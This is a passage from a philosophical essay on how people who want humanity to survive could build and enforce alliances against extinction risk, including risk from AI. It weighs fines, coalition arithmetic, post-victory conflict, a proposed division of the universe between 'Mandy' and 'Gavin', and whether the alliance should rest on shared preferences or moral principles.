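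People who are holding back because they fear acting alone need to know that they have allies, and they can learn this from a declaration like this one. But signing it is easy and commits nobody to anything, so it is weak evidence of what the signatories would give up. The declaration is even less useful when each person would rather let others make the sacrifice.

In that case people need an agreement that someone can enforce. In the version of the two-company example where carrying on while the other stops is worth 12, the first company gains 2 by breaking the agreement if the other complies. Inspectors who catch half of all violations would need to impose a fine worth more than 4. If the first company expects its rival to cheat too, cheating is worth 4 rather than 0, and the fine has to be worth more than 8. If inspectors catch more violations, smaller fines are enough.

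Governments could impose such fines on companies within their borders. Governments face the same problem with one another, but no higher authority can fine them. They can threaten to end trade or to resume their own programmes, and they can inspect one another. Whether that is enough depends on how easily a country could hide what it was doing.

### People outside the coalition

A coalition against extinction may need to include nearly everyone who could cause it. If fifty organisations each had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of destroying humanity, the chance of extinction in a given year would be about 39 per cent. If forty-five of them stopped, it would fall to about 5 per cent. But if the other five carried on for twenty years, the chance of extinction over that period would be about 63 per cent.

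Some of those who carry on may share Ana's fear but hope that other people will take the precautions. Some may want something different. One participant in an online discussion of AI and loyalty said he felt much more loyal to people now alive than to the human species with all its possible descendants. Faster progress in AI might bring medical advances in time to save old people who would otherwise die, so he has a reason to oppose Ana if she wants to slow AI down for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

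He added that if people choose their allies for advantage, they would do better to side with future AIs than with future human beings, because the AIs will probably be more powerful. This is a sensible objection to anyone who treats descendants as potential allies, but AIs that don't exist yet can't promise to return the favour. Ana also has reasons for wanting great-grandchildren other than their usefulness to her, so their weakness doesn't give her a reason to change sides.

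The coalition can try to persuade outsiders, pay them or force them. Ana cannot justify forcing someone by appealing to her preference alone. But if the outsiders are endangering people's lives, she can appeal to the widely accepted principle that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent. This is a moral claim, but a much more modest one than the claim that humanity's survival is best.

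The principle covers reckless experiments, but not Faggella's gentler hope that people will one day come to prefer a worthy successor. If the last generation lives comfortably and freely decides to have no children, nobody has endangered anyone. Ana could argue against that future or have children herself, but she couldn't call either self-defence.

### After the danger has passed

Allies often turn against each other after defeating a common enemy. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, but the two sides were soon preparing for war with each other. People who work together to prevent human extinction might similarly come into conflict over questions they had put aside, such as whether parents may alter their children's genes and who may settle other planets.

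If they expect this quarrel, they may never form the alliance. Suppose Ben would value humanity's survival at 10 if his community kept its way of life, but at only 1 if Ana's allies used their victory to abolish it. He would then have little reason to strengthen Ana's side, even though he wants humanity to survive. The members may first have to agree on how they will treat one another after they succeed.

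A commenter on an essay about extinction risk imagined a harder case. One third of humanity thinks that life without liberty is worse than meaningless, one third cares most about earning rewards, and one third wants pure bliss. Each group would regard a universe full of what another group wanted as much worse than extinction. Each might value its own future at 10, extinction at 0 and either rival future at −10. If all three groups are equally likely to win everything, humanity's survival has an expected value of (10 − 10 − 10)/3, or about −3.3, for each group, so they would all prefer extinction.

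Someone replied that these groups would have a great deal to gain from compromise. If they divided the universe into thirds and each group were indifferent to what happened in the other two regions, each would get 10/3. If each group hated what the others did anywhere, dividing the universe would be as bad as the gamble, at −3.3. The compromise would then have to stop each group from doing whatever the others hated most. The original commenter doubted that any stable arrangement could make such groups cooperate reliably.

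### A billion light years for Mandy

One of Panickssery's readers proposed a bargain between people like Ana and people who want the impartially best future. He called the two sides Mundane Mandy and Galaxy-brain Gavin. Mandy wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, with respect for things people hold sacred. Gavin counts everyone's welfare equally, whether their minds run on brains or computers, and cares in proportion to how many are affected. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years of Earth, and Gavin would get everything from there out to 45 billion light years.

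Another reader answered that civilisation could reach only about 10 billion light years, and wondered whether Mandy cared about anything beyond the solar system. With that correction, and if galaxies are evenly spread, her region would contain about a thousandth of the reachable galaxies, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If 20 billion galaxies are reachable, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, her region would still contain about 20 million.

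The bargain looks promising because the two sides want such different amounts. Suppose they would otherwise fight for control, each with an even chance of getting everything. If Mandy needs only a small region, the bargain raises her chance of getting what she wants from 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Gavin's expected share rises from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent. He should refuse only if he is more than 99.9 per cent sure of winning the whole universe without her consent.

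A third reader thought Mandy would reject Gavin's offer, because she doesn't want to risk everything she cares about now for a small chance of his utopia. If, for example, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving without the machines Gavin needs and an 80 per cent chance with them, building them would make Mandy less likely to get what she wants. Gavin offers her the nearby galaxies in return, but her descendants could have lived there anyway.

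This objection depends on how the machines would affect humanity's chance of survival. If they would raise it by preventing enough other disasters, Mandy would have a reason of her own to build them. If they would lower it, Gavin has to offer something that reduces the danger, and the obvious offer is to wait. At the rate of loss mentioned earlier, about one galaxy a year, he would lose one galaxy in 20 million by waiting a thousand years. He should be glad to accept this loss if the delay makes the machines even slightly safer. The people most likely to object to a delay are those who hope that AI will cure them before they die.

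Another reader suggested that people differ in how fast a change they find comfortable, how much risk they would let others take to advance technology, and how well they think people who stay behind the frontier should be able to live. There could be many regions that change at different speeds, instead of two with one border between them. This would suit people whose preferences fall between Mandy's and Gavin's, but there would be more borders to guard.

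Guarding even one may be difficult. Gavin's successors would control about a thousand times as many galaxies as Mandy's, and might see no reason to honour an agreement their ancestors made. She would need to secure protection that didn't depend on their goodwill before they became so powerful.

Dividing the universe would also affect the genealogical argument. Alexander discusses colonists who leave for space and lose all contact with Earth. Family lines couldn't merge between the two populations, which would evolve into different species over millions of years. If the colonists left next century, Ana might have descendants in only one population, but if they left after her line had spread to everyone, she would have descendants in both. Someone who cares about her line therefore has a further reason to want people to stay in contact for a few thousand years before separating.

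### An alliance of wishes or of principles

People who want descendants could instead try to build their alliance on moral claims. If preventing extinction is a duty, then someone who enjoys the protection but contributes nothing is behaving badly, and the others can say so. People also act from duty when doing so would never be worth it to them personally. Foot's volunteers kept defending Leningrad without working out how much each of them improved the city's chances.

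Moral claims can also apply to people who don't share the wish. Ana can tell a man who has no interest in the future that extinction would wrong the people it killed, while her wish for grandchildren gives him no reason to help. And if Enoch is right that people with conflicting preferences generally owe each other a compromise, an alliance that appeals only to a preference may have to compromise with Faggella.

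But moral agreement can be fragile. Some people oppose extinction because they think it would prevent billions of happy lives, some because God gave human beings the Earth, and some because killing is wrong. A utilitarian in the first group would stop opposing it if someone convinced him that machines would be happier. So would Clara, who wants only to do what is right. Such an argument would not move Ana, because her opposition never depended on humans being happier.

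Ana has a different weakness as an ally. Suppose the people building a dangerous machine offered her family places in a well-stocked colony on Mars. If she wants only her own descendants to survive, and trusts the offer, she has no reason to stay in the alliance. The builders could make the same offer to the alliance's most powerful members and leave everyone else without protection. Clara would refuse as long as she thought the project was wrong, and someone who wanted humanity as a whole to survive would refuse if the colony was too small to last.

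It is easier to bargain over preferences than over moral beliefs. Two people who want different amounts of land can divide it without either admitting a mistake. But someone who believes that replacing humanity would be mass murder could hardly accept it in half the universe. An alliance based on shared preferences can also include people who think humanity's end would be neither good nor bad but still don't want it to happen.

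The members could treat survival as something they want, and treat keeping promises and contributing their share as things they owe each other. Similarly, neighbours who build a flood wall can agree that it is unfair for one household to benefit without contributing, without claiming that the world would be worse if the valley were under water. Ana would then be making a moral claim only about how to behave within the alliance. Faggella could accept that claim and still refuse to join.
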